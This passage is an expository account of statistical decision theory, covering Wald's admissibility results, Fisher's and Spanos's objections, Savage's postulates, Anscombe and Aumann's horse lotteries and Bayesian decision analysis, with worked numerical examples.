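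Wald's theorem covers only rules whose risk has an upper limit. To show that every other rule is inferior to a Bayes solution in the strict sense, he also needed the set of possible states to be compact, which roughly means that no sequence of states goes to infinity or approaches a limit outside the set. Without compactness, the theorem must also include limits of Bayes solutions. For example, suppose a statistician observes x, which equals an unknown number plus a normal error of variance 1, and wants a small squared error. If her prior for the number is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, the Bayes estimate is x·v/(v + 1), or 0.9x when v is 9. The natural estimate, x itself, is not the Bayes solution for any such v, but the Bayes estimates approach it as v grows.

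For problems with only two states, Neyman and Egon Pearson had already shown that a rule is admissible if it bases the choice on whether the ratio of the data's probabilities in the two states exceeds some threshold. A flag is eight times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one, and no flag is 2/9 times as probable. A threshold between these numbers means following the test, a lower one means always repairing, and a higher one means never repairing. Wald proved the converse, that every admissible rule has this form. These rules, which Neyman and Pearson had derived from error probabilities, are also the Bayes solutions.

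Wald did not become a Bayesian as a result. In 1950 he wrote that he used priors "merely as mathematical tools" and did not assume that they exist. This was consistent, because the theorem shows only that a good rule is best for some prior, not that anyone believes that prior. In the owner's case, minimax regret corresponds to a probability of 1/3 for a fault, but this would rise to 0.53 if a repair cost 20 instead of 10. The price of a repair is not evidence about the machine, so neither number can be her degree of belief.

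The position is harder to defend when she has several decisions to make. Suppose that she has two machines from one batch, so that both are faulty or both are sound, and that repairing the first costs 10 and the second 20. If she applies minimax regret to each separately, she follows the test with probability 0.37 for the first and 0.59 for the second. Following it with probability 0.27 for the first and 0.69 for the second would lower her total risk by 0.2 if the machines are faulty and by 0.9 if they are sound. Each of her original rules was admissible, but the pair was not, because the two rules correspond to different probabilities that the machines are faulty. She can avoid this by applying minimax to both machines at once, but in principle she would then have to treat all her decisions as one large problem. Savage wrote in 1972 that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably"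 to personal probabilities, and this example is a good reason to agree. However, it only gives her a reason to use the same probability for both decisions, not a reason to choose any particular one.

### Fisher's objection

Ronald Fisher rejected the whole approach. He thought rules for accepting and rejecting suited factories inspecting their goods, but not scientists, who draw conclusions. "In inductive inference", he wrote in 1955, "we introduce no cost functions for faulty judgments", since nobody can work out the consequences of such judgments. Neyman, by contrast, held that a test is a rule of behaviour even when the study is done "for the sake of scientific curiosity", as Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) recount in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*.

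Spanos has revived Fisher's case, pointing out that losses bring in information that is not in the data. A laboratory scientist, a drug company and a government may act differently on the same trial because their losses differ, but they all have the same evidence about the drug. Likewise, a flag is eight times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one, whatever a repair costs. The choice of loss also affects estimates. Laplace's astronomer reported the median because he wanted a small average absolute error. If he had wanted a small average squared error, he should have reported the mean, and his observations do not determine which error he should minimize.

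Spanos also argues that admissibility is a poor standard for estimators. The rule of always estimating an unknown average as 7405926, whatever the data, is admissible because no other rule does as well if that happens to be the true value. Conversely, a sensible method can be inadmissible. Suppose we measure three unrelated quantities once each, with errors of variance 1, and get 2, 1 and 2. The natural estimates are the readings themselves. Charles Stein and Willard James showed that shrinking all the readings towards zero, in this case by multiplying each by 8/9, gives a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values. Spanos replies that total error is irrelevant to someone who wants to learn each true value.

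These examples show that admissibility excludes too little and that Stein's result depends on the loss. Decision theorists can accept both points. Wald used admissibility to discard rules, and he needed a prior or minimax to choose among the rest. A person who cares about only one of the three quantities has a different loss, and Stein's result gives her no reason to shrink her estimate.

Spanos's more radical claim is that a frequentist should judge an estimator only at the true value of the unknown quantity. But the frequentist does not know which value is true, so she has to check how the estimator would do at each possible value. Spanos prefers to require consistency, meaning that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of observations grows without limit. This excludes the fixed guess of 7405926, but not guessing 7405926 for the first million observations and using the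 average of all the observations so far after that.

Other defenders of Wald denied that inference is a separate activity. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics – Are There Any?*, considered the usual distinctions between inference and decision either illusory or the result of practical difficulty in describing the problem precisely. Le Cam (1977), in *A Note on Metastatistics*, professed not to understand what "inference" means, and thought that the only relevant precept might be "Do the best you can". On this view, publishing a conclusion is an act like any other, and a misleading conclusion does harm. That is true, but Fisher was complaining about the very practical difficulty that Kiefer mentions. Wald himself admitted that the loss from wrongly accepting a scientific hypothesis may be hard to quantify. He suggested counting every wrong decision as 1 and every right one as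 0, which turns the risk into a probability of error. This keeps the decision framework, but the resulting loss hardly describes anyone's actual interests.

### Wald's theory in economics today

The economist Charles Manski complained in 2021 that econometrics, the branch of economics that analyses data, had never embraced statistical decision theory. Armstrong and colleagues answer that economists use it all the time without saying so. A researcher who runs a randomised trial typically tests the hypothesis that a programme has no effect. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of claiming an effect that does not exist, and makes the trial large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a chosen size. In Wald's terms, she keeps the worst-case risk below a limit, where a false claim has a loss of 1 and a missed effect a loss of ¼.

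The more serious complaint is that these losses are the wrong ones for policy. Suppose a training programme raises yearly earnings by an estimated 100 dollars after its costs, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 80. A test at the 5 per cent level requires an estimate of at least 1.64 standard errors, about 132 dollars, so the researcher does not reject the hypothesis of no effect. Since 2004 Manski and others have instead measured the loss by the earnings people forgo when the government chooses the worse option. With this loss, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt the programme whenever its estimated effect is above zero. The 5 per cent test minimises maximum regret only if a dollar lost by adopting a harmful programme counts as much as 102 dollars lost by rejecting a useful one. Few governments would defend that ratio, although some extra caution about replacing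 a policy that already works is reasonable. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have also used regret to decide how large a trial should be.

Savage's group argument has also been applied to the analysis plans that economists increasingly register before they collect data. Armstrong and colleagues compare registering a plan to an agreement among specialists with different priors, who accept a rule in advance because its risk is small for all of them. The agreement has to be binding, because a specialist who firmly believes that a programme is useless will want to withdraw if the test indicates that it works. Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors want to allow some analysis outside the plan. In a 2021 model by Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro, the researcher reports a summary of her data, and each reader makes her own decision using her own prior and losses.

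## Subjective probability: Savage in 1954, Anscombe and Aumann in 1963

Wald's machine owner could not have used the 1944 theorem, because it applies to lotteries with known probabilities and she had no probability for a fault. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that many people regard probability as a personal estimate, but they wanted to use it to measure utility, so they needed numbers that did not depend on anyone's opinion. On page 19 of their book they insisted on the "perfectly well founded interpretation of probability as frequency in long runs". In the second footnote on that page they added that anyone who objects to frequencies can axiomatise probability and preference together, and they promised to discuss this on another occasion. According to Giocoli, Leonard Savage took that opportunity in his 1954 book.

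According to the HET Website, some frequentists leave one-time events, such as the 2000 American presidential election, outside the theory of probability. The ice-cream vendor can find out how many June days are nice, but she has to decide about tomorrow, given the clouds she sees this evening.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working independently of Ramsey, argued in the 1930s that a person's bets reveal her degrees of belief. She can believe what she likes, as long as she never accepts a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, has spent $1.10 and will get back exactly $1. To avoid such losses, her prices for the two tickets must add up to a dollar, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. Savage took his view of probability mainly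 from de Finetti. But money bets measure beliefs accurately only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor, which was not true of Caius the merchant, so Savage set out to derive beliefs and utilities together.

### Acts in place of lotteries

In Savage's best-known example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten.

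| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The table contains no probabilities. Savage's theory is about preferences among acts like these three, but it requires preferences over many more acts than a cook really has. Six outcomes and two states make 36 acts. One of them gives "five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted" in both states, which is impossible if the egg is rotten. Constant acts like this one, which give the same outcome in every state, matter because preferences among them show how a person ranks the outcomes.

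An act may also be a whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong, make toast". In the extreme case, a person makes one decision in her life, about how to live it. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess completely. In practice people isolate a "small world" with a few states, but he could give no general rule for choosing it.

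### The postulates

*The Foundations of Statistics* has seven postulates, which Savage labelled P1 to P7. The act (f if E, h if not) has the outcomes of f in states where the event E happens and the outcomes of h in all other states.

P1 requires preferences among acts to be complete and transitive. Savage offered no proof that a rational person must obey it. He reported that when he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs. When he compared the three preferences side by side, he said, he always found that he no longer held one of them. He considered letting some acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

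P2 is the sure-thing principle in its formal version. If two acts have the same outcomes outside E, those shared outcomes make no difference to the preference between them:

(f if E, h if not) ≽ (g if E, h if not) exactly when (f if E, k if not) ≽ (g if E, k if not).

In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage did not make this reasoning a postulate, because it is about what the man would do if he knew something, and the theory has no account of knowledge. P2 replaces "if he knew E" with a comparison of acts that differ only on E.

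Mayo-Wilson (2014) shows in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* that the businessman's conclusion then follows in two steps. The starting plan is not to buy. Changing it to "buy if the Republican wins" is an improvement. Changing it to buy if the Democrat wins as well is a further improvement, since by P2 it does not matter what the plan prescribes if the Republican wins. The plan is now simply to buy.

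The principle fails if the act influences the event. Revising makes a student more likely to pass, but she could use the principle to argue against it, because revising is a waste of time if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail. Savage's framework has one set of probabilities for all acts, so the states have to be things that the choice does not affect, such as which questions are on the exam.

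The other postulates are these.

- P3: events do not change the ranking of outcomes. Unless a person considers E virtually impossible, she prefers outcome x to outcome y given E exactly when she prefers x to y.
- P4: the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then (x if E, y if not) ≽ (x if F, y if not) exactly when (x′ if E, y′ if not) ≽ (x′ if F, y′ if not).
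- P5: she prefers at least one outcome to another.
- P6: sufficiently unlikely events cannot overturn a preference. If f ≻ g and x is any outcome, she can divide the states into finitely many events such that putting x in place of the outcomes of f, or of g, on any one of them leaves f ≻ g.
- P7: if she likes f no better than any of the outcomes that g might give, she does not prefer f to g. This is needed only for acts with infinitely many outcomes.

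P3 again requires that an outcome include everything that matters. Savage imagined someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. He prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic was not near water. This would violate P3 if owning a suit or a racket were an outcome. Savage answered that the outcomes are instead things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim.

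P6 plays the role of the continuity axiom. A person can find events that are small enough by tossing a coin many times, even if she doesn't think the coin is fair, because any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes negligible. But P6 cannot hold with only finitely many states, so the omelette table has to include the coin tosses before the theorem applies.

In 1954 Savage thought that one might reasonably assume an upper limit to utility, but he left the question open. Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's seven postulates imply both an upper and a lower limit. The postulates therefore rule out Bernoulli's logarithmic utility if fortunes can grow without end.

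### From bets to beliefs

To find out which of two events a person considers more probable, Savage proposed offering a bet. A man holds a brown egg and a white egg. We promise him a dollar if he names one of them and it turns out to be good, and we replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he names the brown egg, he considers it the more likely to be good. In general,

Event E is at least as probable as event F for an agent if the agent weakly prefers (x if E, y if not) to (x if F, y if not), where the agent strictly prefers x to y.

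Savage's postulate P4 ensures that which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes. Savage distrusted direct questions about probability, because an opinion that never affects what a person does has no bearing on a theory of decision.

Observing a person's choice does not reveal how he ranks the options he rejected. If a man who feels hot chooses a swim over a shower and a beer, we don't learn whether he prefers the shower to the beer. The statistician Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever he ranked higher. If the man obeys the sure-thing principle, he has a reason to rank them truthfully, because his ranking of any two options matters only if those two are drawn.

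The ordering of events behaves as an ordering by probability should. It is complete and transitive, and no event is less probable than an impossible one. Adding the same event G to both E and F, when G overlaps neither, does not change which is more probable. This follows from P2. Bets on E and on F both give the worse prize on G, and changing that shared prize to the better one turns them into bets on "E or G" and "F or G". By P2, this change does not affect which bet is preferred.

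These properties do not guarantee that numerical probabilities exist. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found an ordering of finitely many events that has all of them but matches no assignment of probabilities. Savage also needed P6, which he used to prove that a person can divide the states into as many equally probable events as she likes. De Finetti had assumed this without proof, and Savage thought such an assumption could fairly be called "flagrantly ad hoc".

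Equally probable events can be used to measure a person's subjective probabilities. Suppose the vendor considers all 1,024 results of ten coin tosses equally probable. She would rather bet on nice weather than on any 614 of them, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on nice weather. Her probability of nice weather therefore lies between 614/1024 and 615/1024, or between about 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the interval, and only one number lies in all such intervals.

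With these probabilities, each act with finitely many outcomes becomes a lottery. Savage proved that a person is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, which is what his reply to Allais had required. He also derived the independence axiom from P2 by mixing two acts with a third on an event of the right probability, and continuity from P6. He could then reuse the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof, in which each lottery matches a chance of the best outcome. The result is that a person who satisfies the postulates prefers the act with the higher value of

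P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … ,

where the probabilities P are unique and the utilities u are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. An integral replaces the sum if there are infinitely many states. Both P and u come from the preferences, and neither is an assumption.

### A horse race and a roulette wheel

In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann published a much shorter derivation, in which the person can use gambles with known odds, such as roulette, as well as gambles without them, such as a horse race. An act in their framework, called a "horse lottery", gives the holder a roulette ticket that depends on which horse wins.

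The woman in the earlier example assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 0.6 to winning 40 dollars and 1 to winning 100 dollars. Suppose that her preferences over roulette tickets satisfy the 1944 axioms, and that three horses called Arrow, Bella and Comet are running in a race. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if Arrow wins and a roulette ticket that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5. For Bella, the matching chance is 0.3. These numbers look like her probabilities, but probabilities must be additive, so a ticket that pays 100 dollars if either Arrow or Bella wins would have to match a chance of 0.8.

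Suppose that a fair coin decides whether she gets the bet on Arrow or the bet on Bella. By independence, she may swap each bet for its matching roulette ticket, so the arrangement is as good as a chance of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.4 of winning 100 dollars. We can also describe the arrangement horse by horse. If Arrow or Bella wins, she has an even chance of holding the winning bet, and if Comet wins, she gets nothing. She therefore has an even chance of a bet on "Arrow or Bella". This is as good as a 0.4 chance of the money only if the bet on "Arrow or Bella" matches a 0.8 chance. The same argument gives Comet 0.2.

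The two descriptions are equivalent only if she does not care whether the coin falls before or after the race. Anscombe and Aumann assumed this explicitly, but people who dislike betting on unknown odds, as in the experiments Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, may well care about the order.

One more axiom, monotonicity, covers complicated acts. If she likes the roulette ticket from f at least as much as the one from g, whichever horse wins, then she likes f at least as much as g. So only the utility of each ticket matters. Suppose an act gives her 40 dollars if Arrow wins, an even chance of 100 dollars if Bella wins, and 100 dollars for certain if Comet wins. The utilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 1. Weighted by her probabilities for the horses, they give the act an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65. She should prefer it to 40 dollars for certain, which has a utility of 0.6.

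Anscombe and Aumann's theorem works with three horses, whereas Savage's P6 would require infinitely many states. However, they presuppose probabilities for the wheel, and according to HET Website their theorem also loses some generality. Only Savage's theorem shows whether probability can rest on preference alone. Anscombe and Aumann's shorter proof is just as good for someone who already accepts that a fair wheel has known odds, and it shows more clearly what it means to have a degree of belief of 0.3.

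In *Savage Revisited* (1986), the statistician Glenn Shafer treats an analysis by subjective expected utility as an argument that compares a decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, such as a bet on the wheel. In his view, the comparison may or may not be convincing. It is convincing for the woman at the races if she really finds that 0.3 matches her opinion of Bella, but less so if she has no opinion and makes up a number because someone insists on one.

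### When money is worth more in some states

The probabilities are unique only under the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. HET Website, citing the economist Edi Karni, calls this the hidden assumption behind inferring beliefs from bets. If someone bets on a horse because he likes its name, an observer would wrongly conclude that he expects it to win.

The vendor's bets suggest a belief of 0.6 in nice weather. Suppose, however, that every dollar is worth twice as much to her on a nice day, because there is more to do with it, and that her actual degree of belief is only 3/7, about 0.43. When she compares bets, what counts is her belief multiplied by the worth of a dollar, so an observer who ignores the difference in worth will calculate

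(3/7 × 2) ÷ (3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1) = 0.6.

Her choices are the same as those of a woman who believes in nice weather to degree 0.6 and enjoys money equally in all weathers. P3 does not exclude her, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. P4 does not exclude her either, since doubling the worth of every prize does not change which event she would rather bet on. New evidence does not distinguish the two women. The forecast of sunshine raises her real belief from 3/7 to 2/3 and her apparent belief from 0.6 to 0.8, and both women order the ice cream.

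In a more extreme case, a woman without family may see no use for money that arrives after her death, and so be indifferent between all bets that pay only if she dies this year. If outcomes are sums of money, Savage's definitions imply that she considers her death this year virtually impossible.

Savage noticed a similar problem in his discussion of small worlds. If a small-world outcome such as "having a car" is really a gamble whose value depends on the state, the probabilities derived from the small world may differ from the person's true ones, by the same formula as in the vendor's case. Savage thought this was unlikely in practice, but he could not give a usable test for it, which he called "ground for caution". He considered lotteries safe because the number on a ticket does not normally affect how much anyone enjoys a car, and for the same reason a roulette wheel is a better measuring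 instrument than the weather.

If the outcomes include the weather, so that "fifty dollars on a sunny day" differs from "fifty dollars on a rainy day", the constant acts that both theorems need are no longer possible. No act can give "fifty dollars on a sunny day" in every state. The theory loses nothing as a guide to choice, since every way of factoring the products of probability and utility recommends the same acts. But the ambiguity undermines the claim that preferences reveal what a person believes, which matters to a scientist who wants to report a probability rather than merely act on it.

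### How Savage became a Bayesian

Early in his book, Savage promised to show that frequentist procedures were, on the whole, consistent with personal probability. He did not write the book to overthrow frequentist statistics. According to Giocoli, Savage planned to use the first seven chapters to develop a theory of rational choice for one person. He would then use Wald's minimax rule, interpreted as a compromise within a group, to justify frequentist procedures, and finally replace the rule with expected utility wherever beliefs were precise enough.

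The plan partly worked for estimating a single number, but it failed for confidence intervals. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples. Savage asked what use it would be to someone who has to act. She needs the best number to act on, and he concluded that knowing its accuracy could satisfy only her "idle curiosity". The book stops soon afterwards, without a concluding chapter. In the preface to the 1972 edition he wrote that "Freud alone could explain" how the promise had survived so many revisions.

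By then Savage had changed his view of existing statistical practice. In a 1959 lecture to London statisticians, reproduced in Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he said that he had once expected personal probability to justify that practice but now expected it to change it. He later said that he took Bayesian statistics seriously only once he recognised the likelihood principle, which he had not known when he wrote his 1954 book. The principle states that everything an experiment reveals about an unknown quantity is contained in the probability of the observed data under each possible value of that quantity.

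His example was a sample of 100 flies, six of which have red eyes. If the true proportion of red-eyed flies is λ, the probability of this result is proportional to λ⁶(1 − λ)⁹⁴, whether the experimenter planned to examine 100 flies or to continue until he found six with red eyes. The probabilities under the two plans differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior is the same. But a frequentist who wants an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over repeated samples, has to know which plan the experimenter followed. The estimate is 6/100, or 6 per cent, under the first plan and 5/99, or about 5.05 per cent, under the second.

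Savage found it absurd that the experimenter's intentions should matter once the data on the flies are in. Frequentists reply that intentions do matter, because an experimenter who may stop whenever the count looks damaging to a theory can mislead people far more often than his figures suggest. Each side is right about its own question, since the Bayesian asks what these data show about λ and the frequentist asks how often a procedure leads to error. Savage had decided that a person who must form an opinion needs an answer to the Bayesian's question. He told his audience that the data can show people only how to modify their opinions.

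He admitted that few people could give precise odds on whether the moon is covered in fine dust. He compared this to the difficulty of naming the price at which one would sell one's car, and pointed out that economists do not abandon the concept of price because of that difficulty.

Giocoli holds that in 1954 Savage fully endorsed only one of the three tenets of Bayesianism, the maximisation of expected utility. This seems too strong for the first half of Savage's book, which derives personal probabilities and explains how observations should change them, but it is fair for the second half, where he was willing to set aside vague beliefs and use minimax.

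### The 1944 theorem and the three tenets

The theories of 1944, 1954 and 1963 meet the three requirements for a Bayesian decision-maker to different degrees.

| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Anscombe and Aumann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for unknown facts | presupposed | derived from preferences | derived for the race, presupposed for the wheel |
| Updating by Bayes' rule | absent | follows for plans made in advance | follows for plans made in advance |
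| Maximising expected utility | derived | derived | derived |

The 1944 theory comes closest to updating in its rule for two-stage lotteries, which multiplies probabilities. But the odds at each stage are fixed from the start, whatever the person learns, so the theory cannot represent Caius's inference from a shipwreck to a dangerous route. A Bayesian can still use her own degrees of belief as the probabilities in the lotteries, and the theorem then works for her. *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) describes expected utility as a hypothesis with separate axiomatic foundations for objective and subjective uncertainty.

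Savage's theorem yields Bayesian updating, but only for plans made before the evidence arrives. Before she hears the forecast, the vendor gives probability 0.48 to a forecast of sunshine and a nice day, and 0.12 to a forecast of sunshine and a bad day. When she compares plans that differ only if the forecast is for sunshine, P2 makes the outcomes under other forecasts irrelevant, so she weighs nice weather against bad as 0.48 to 0.12. This gives nice weather a probability of 0.8, as Bayes' rule does.

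This is a fact about her preferences today. Savage treated all decisions as timeless, and his postulates do not require her to keep to the plan tomorrow. If she hears the forecast and simply changes her mind, she violates none of them. Getting from conditional preferences to actual learning requires the further premise that she will later want what she now wants herself to do in that case. Most people would accept this premise for someone who has learned the forecast and nothing else, but it is still an extra assumption, like the one that the sequential argument for independence needs.

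Savage's theorem also does not cover uncertainty about mathematical facts. His idealised person never makes a logical mistake, so she cannot be unsure of the ten-thousandth digit of π, although real people can be and may even bet on it. Savage recognised this limitation and doubted that a formal theory of probability for mathematical conjectures could succeed.

### Expected utility without degrees of belief

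In *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective* (2009), the economist Tai-Wei Hu shows that a frequentist can also get the expected utility formula. Hu replaces lotteries with infinite sequences of outcomes in which every outcome has a limiting frequency, and compound lotteries with shuffles of two such sequences. A third sequence, of 0s and 1s, determines at each place whether the next item comes from the first sequence or the second. For example, if the outcomes are x and y, alternating between x, y, x, y, … and y, x, y, x, … gives x, y, y, x, x, y, y, x, ….

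Hu translates the modern von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by replacing mixtures with shuffles. Independence, for example, becomes the condition that shuffling each of two sequences with the same third sequence, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Hu proves that these axioms hold exactly when the person ranks sequences by their long-run average utility. For the woman who gives 40 dollars a utility of 0.6, a sequence that alternates between 100 dollars and nothing has an average utility of 0.5. A sequence that pays 100 dollars once, 40 dollars seven times and nothing twice in every ten places has an average utility of 0.52, which equals the expected utility of the corresponding lottery.

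This vindicates von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that frequencies were enough for their purpose. People in Hu's theory have no degrees of belief, so a person can maximise expected utility without being a Bayesian in any sense that concerns probability. Hu concludes that the 1944 theory is neutral between interpretations of probability.

But the theory is about whole sequences, and nobody ever receives one. By Hu's axioms, getting nothing a million times and then 100 dollars forever is as good as getting 100 dollars from the start, because the limiting frequencies are the same. Hu also gives a version for finite sequences, which needs an extra axiom that repeating a sequence makes it neither better nor worse. Getting 40 dollars once is then as good as getting it ten times. These judgements make sense if the sequence only describes the odds of a single prize, but then we need a further reason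 to let those odds guide a single choice. The vendor also does not know the limiting frequency of nice weather on evenings like this one. She must infer it from a finite record, and the axioms do not help with that. Hu suggests that a frequentist could define subjective probability as a person's own estimate of such a frequency, perhaps with Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, which would bring personal judgement back in.

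The Bayesian case is strongest when there are no agreed frequencies. Giocoli observes that a frequentist cannot accept that a person ranks all acts, because together with Savage's other, more innocuous requirements this forces the person to have personal probabilities. Wald's state-by-state comparison avoids this conclusion by leaving many rules unranked. Minimax also avoids it, by ranking every rule but breaking the sure-thing principle. If one act loses 10 when a machine is faulty, another loses 50, and both lose 100 when it is sound, a minimax decision-maker is indifferent because the worst loss is 100 either way. If both acts instead lose nothing when the machine is sound, she prefers the one that loses 10, although only the part that the two acts share has changed. A frequentist can therefore maximise expected utility where the odds are known, but for a single machine without known odds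 she has to give up either a complete ranking of her options or one of Savage's other postulates.

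## How uncertainty is averaged out: Bayesian decision analysis since 1961

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies his postulates has a probability for every event, but he did not turn this into a method that a manager or an engineer could use. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer took on that job at Harvard Business School.

Columbia University had hired Raiffa to teach Wald's theory after Wald died in an air crash. He also taught significance tests and confidence intervals, which he gradually came to think were largely irrelevant to decisions. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls that a 1954 paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, which used Rubin's sure-thing principle, converted him to subjective probability. His colleagues at Columbia were so hostile to the idea that he kept quiet about it. Schlaifer was a classical Greek scholar with one course in calculus when the business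 school gave him its statistics course. Raiffa told Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that Schlaifer read Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, concluded that they had nothing to say about a businessman's main problem, and worked out a Bayesian theory of decision without having read Savage.

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000) aimed to apply utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. Sceptics thought that the calculations would be too hard and that experts would refuse to state probabilities.

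To simplify the calculations, Raiffa and Schlaifer used conjugate priors, which keep their form when new data arrive. In Savage's fly example, if the prior for the proportion λ of red-eyed flies is proportional to λᵃ(1 − λ)ᵇ, then after a sample with six red-eyed flies and 94 others the posterior is proportional to λᵃ⁺⁶(1 − λ)ᵇ⁺⁹⁴. Updating means adding the counts to the exponents.

Design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford proved willing to give their probabilities, but these were often overconfident. Raiffa recalls that ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time.

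Raiffa taught his students to draw a statistical decision as a tree with four moves.

1. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, or chooses to do without one.
2. Chance determines the data.
3. She chooses an act.
4. Chance reveals the true value of the unknown quantity.

A frequentist accepts probabilities for the data given each possible value of the unknown quantity, but these do not give the odds at moves 2 and 4. A Bayesian calculates them from her prior and Bayes' rule. She can then work backwards from the end of the tree, replacing each chance move with an average and each decision with its best option.

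### One average instead of two

After seeing a ship sink, the merchant Caius has two things to be uncertain about. He does not know whether the route is safe or dangerous, and even if he did, he would not know whether his own ship would arrive. Let θ be the loss rate of the route, x the data he has seen, and y the outcome for him. The expected utility of an act a is then an average inside another average:

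U(a) = Σθ P(θ | x) × [ Σy P(y | θ, a) × u(y) ].

Σθ sums over all possible values of θ, and Σy sums over all outcomes. The expression in square brackets is the expected utility the act would have if the decision maker knew θ. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighted by his posterior probabilities.

For simplicity, we first count in rubles. Caius's posterior probability is 0.2 for the safe route and 0.8 for the dangerous one. His cargo is worth 10,000 rubles, so without insurance he expects to lose 500 rubles on the safe route and 2,000 on the dangerous one. His average expected loss is 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,700 rubles.

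The utility u(y) depends on the outcome and not on θ, so we may add up over θ first:

U(a) = Σy [ Σθ P(y | θ, a) × P(θ | x) ] × u(y) = Σy P(y | x, a) × u(y).

The last expression no longer contains the loss rate. It is a single average over the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome given the data. For Caius, the predictive probability of a wreck is the 0.17 he reached after the first ship sank, and 0.17 × 10,000 is again 1,700 rubles. Statisticians call this integrating out the loss rate, because the sum over θ becomes an integral when θ is continuous.

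The same method works for any utility function. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and a 5 per cent risk, Caius should pay 800 rubles for insurance only if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles. At 17 per cent he should pay it no matter how rich he is, because the premium is less than his expected loss.

This is the reduction of compound lotteries again, with the route as the first stage and the voyage as the second. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory both stages have known odds, but here the 0.8 is only Caius's opinion about the route. Averaging therefore multiplies a degree of belief by a frequency, and someone who thinks these are different kinds of quantity will not accept the 0.17 as a probability. Savage's theorem justifies the multiplication by giving Caius one set of probabilities covering both the route and the voyage.

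### Two coins

A woman knows that one coin is fair. A second coin is equally likely to land heads 20 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time, and she cannot tell which. Her predictive probability of heads on one toss of the second coin is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,

so a bet on one toss is the same lottery with either coin. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent between them, even though she knows everything relevant about one coin and not about the other. Many people would rather bet on the coin they know, and some decision theorists defend them.

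The two coins differ as soon as there are two tosses. The fair coin lands heads twice with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the second coin the probability is

0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34.

A ticket that pays 100 dollars for two heads has an expected value of 25 dollars with a fair coin and 34 dollars with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The values differ because the first toss of the second coin is evidence about its bias. After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the predictive probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The probability of two heads is therefore 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

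So averaging keeps her uncertainty about the bias and turns it into dependence between the tosses. If she replaced the unknown bias with her best estimate, 0.5, she would lose that uncertainty. She would still get the right probability of heads on one toss, but her probability of two heads would be 0.25, which is too low by 0.09. This error equals the variance of the bias, the average squared distance of 0.2 and 0.8 from 0.5. Analysts make the same mistake when they plug an estimate into a formula that is not linear in the unknown quantity.

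Her uncertainty also means she can learn from a trial toss. Suppose she wins a dollar if she correctly calls the next toss. A trial toss of the fair coin is useless. With the other coin, she can call whichever side the trial toss shows and win with probability 0.68 instead of 0.5, so the trial toss is worth 18 cents.

### What a test is worth

The owner of the machine that may be faulty can finish her calculation once she assigns a probability to the fault, say 0.2. As before, a repair costs 10, leaving a faulty machine alone costs 100, and the test flags 80 per cent of faulty machines and 10 per cent of sound ones.

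The predictive probability of a flag is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault is 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 2/3 after a flag, and 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.05, if there is no flag.

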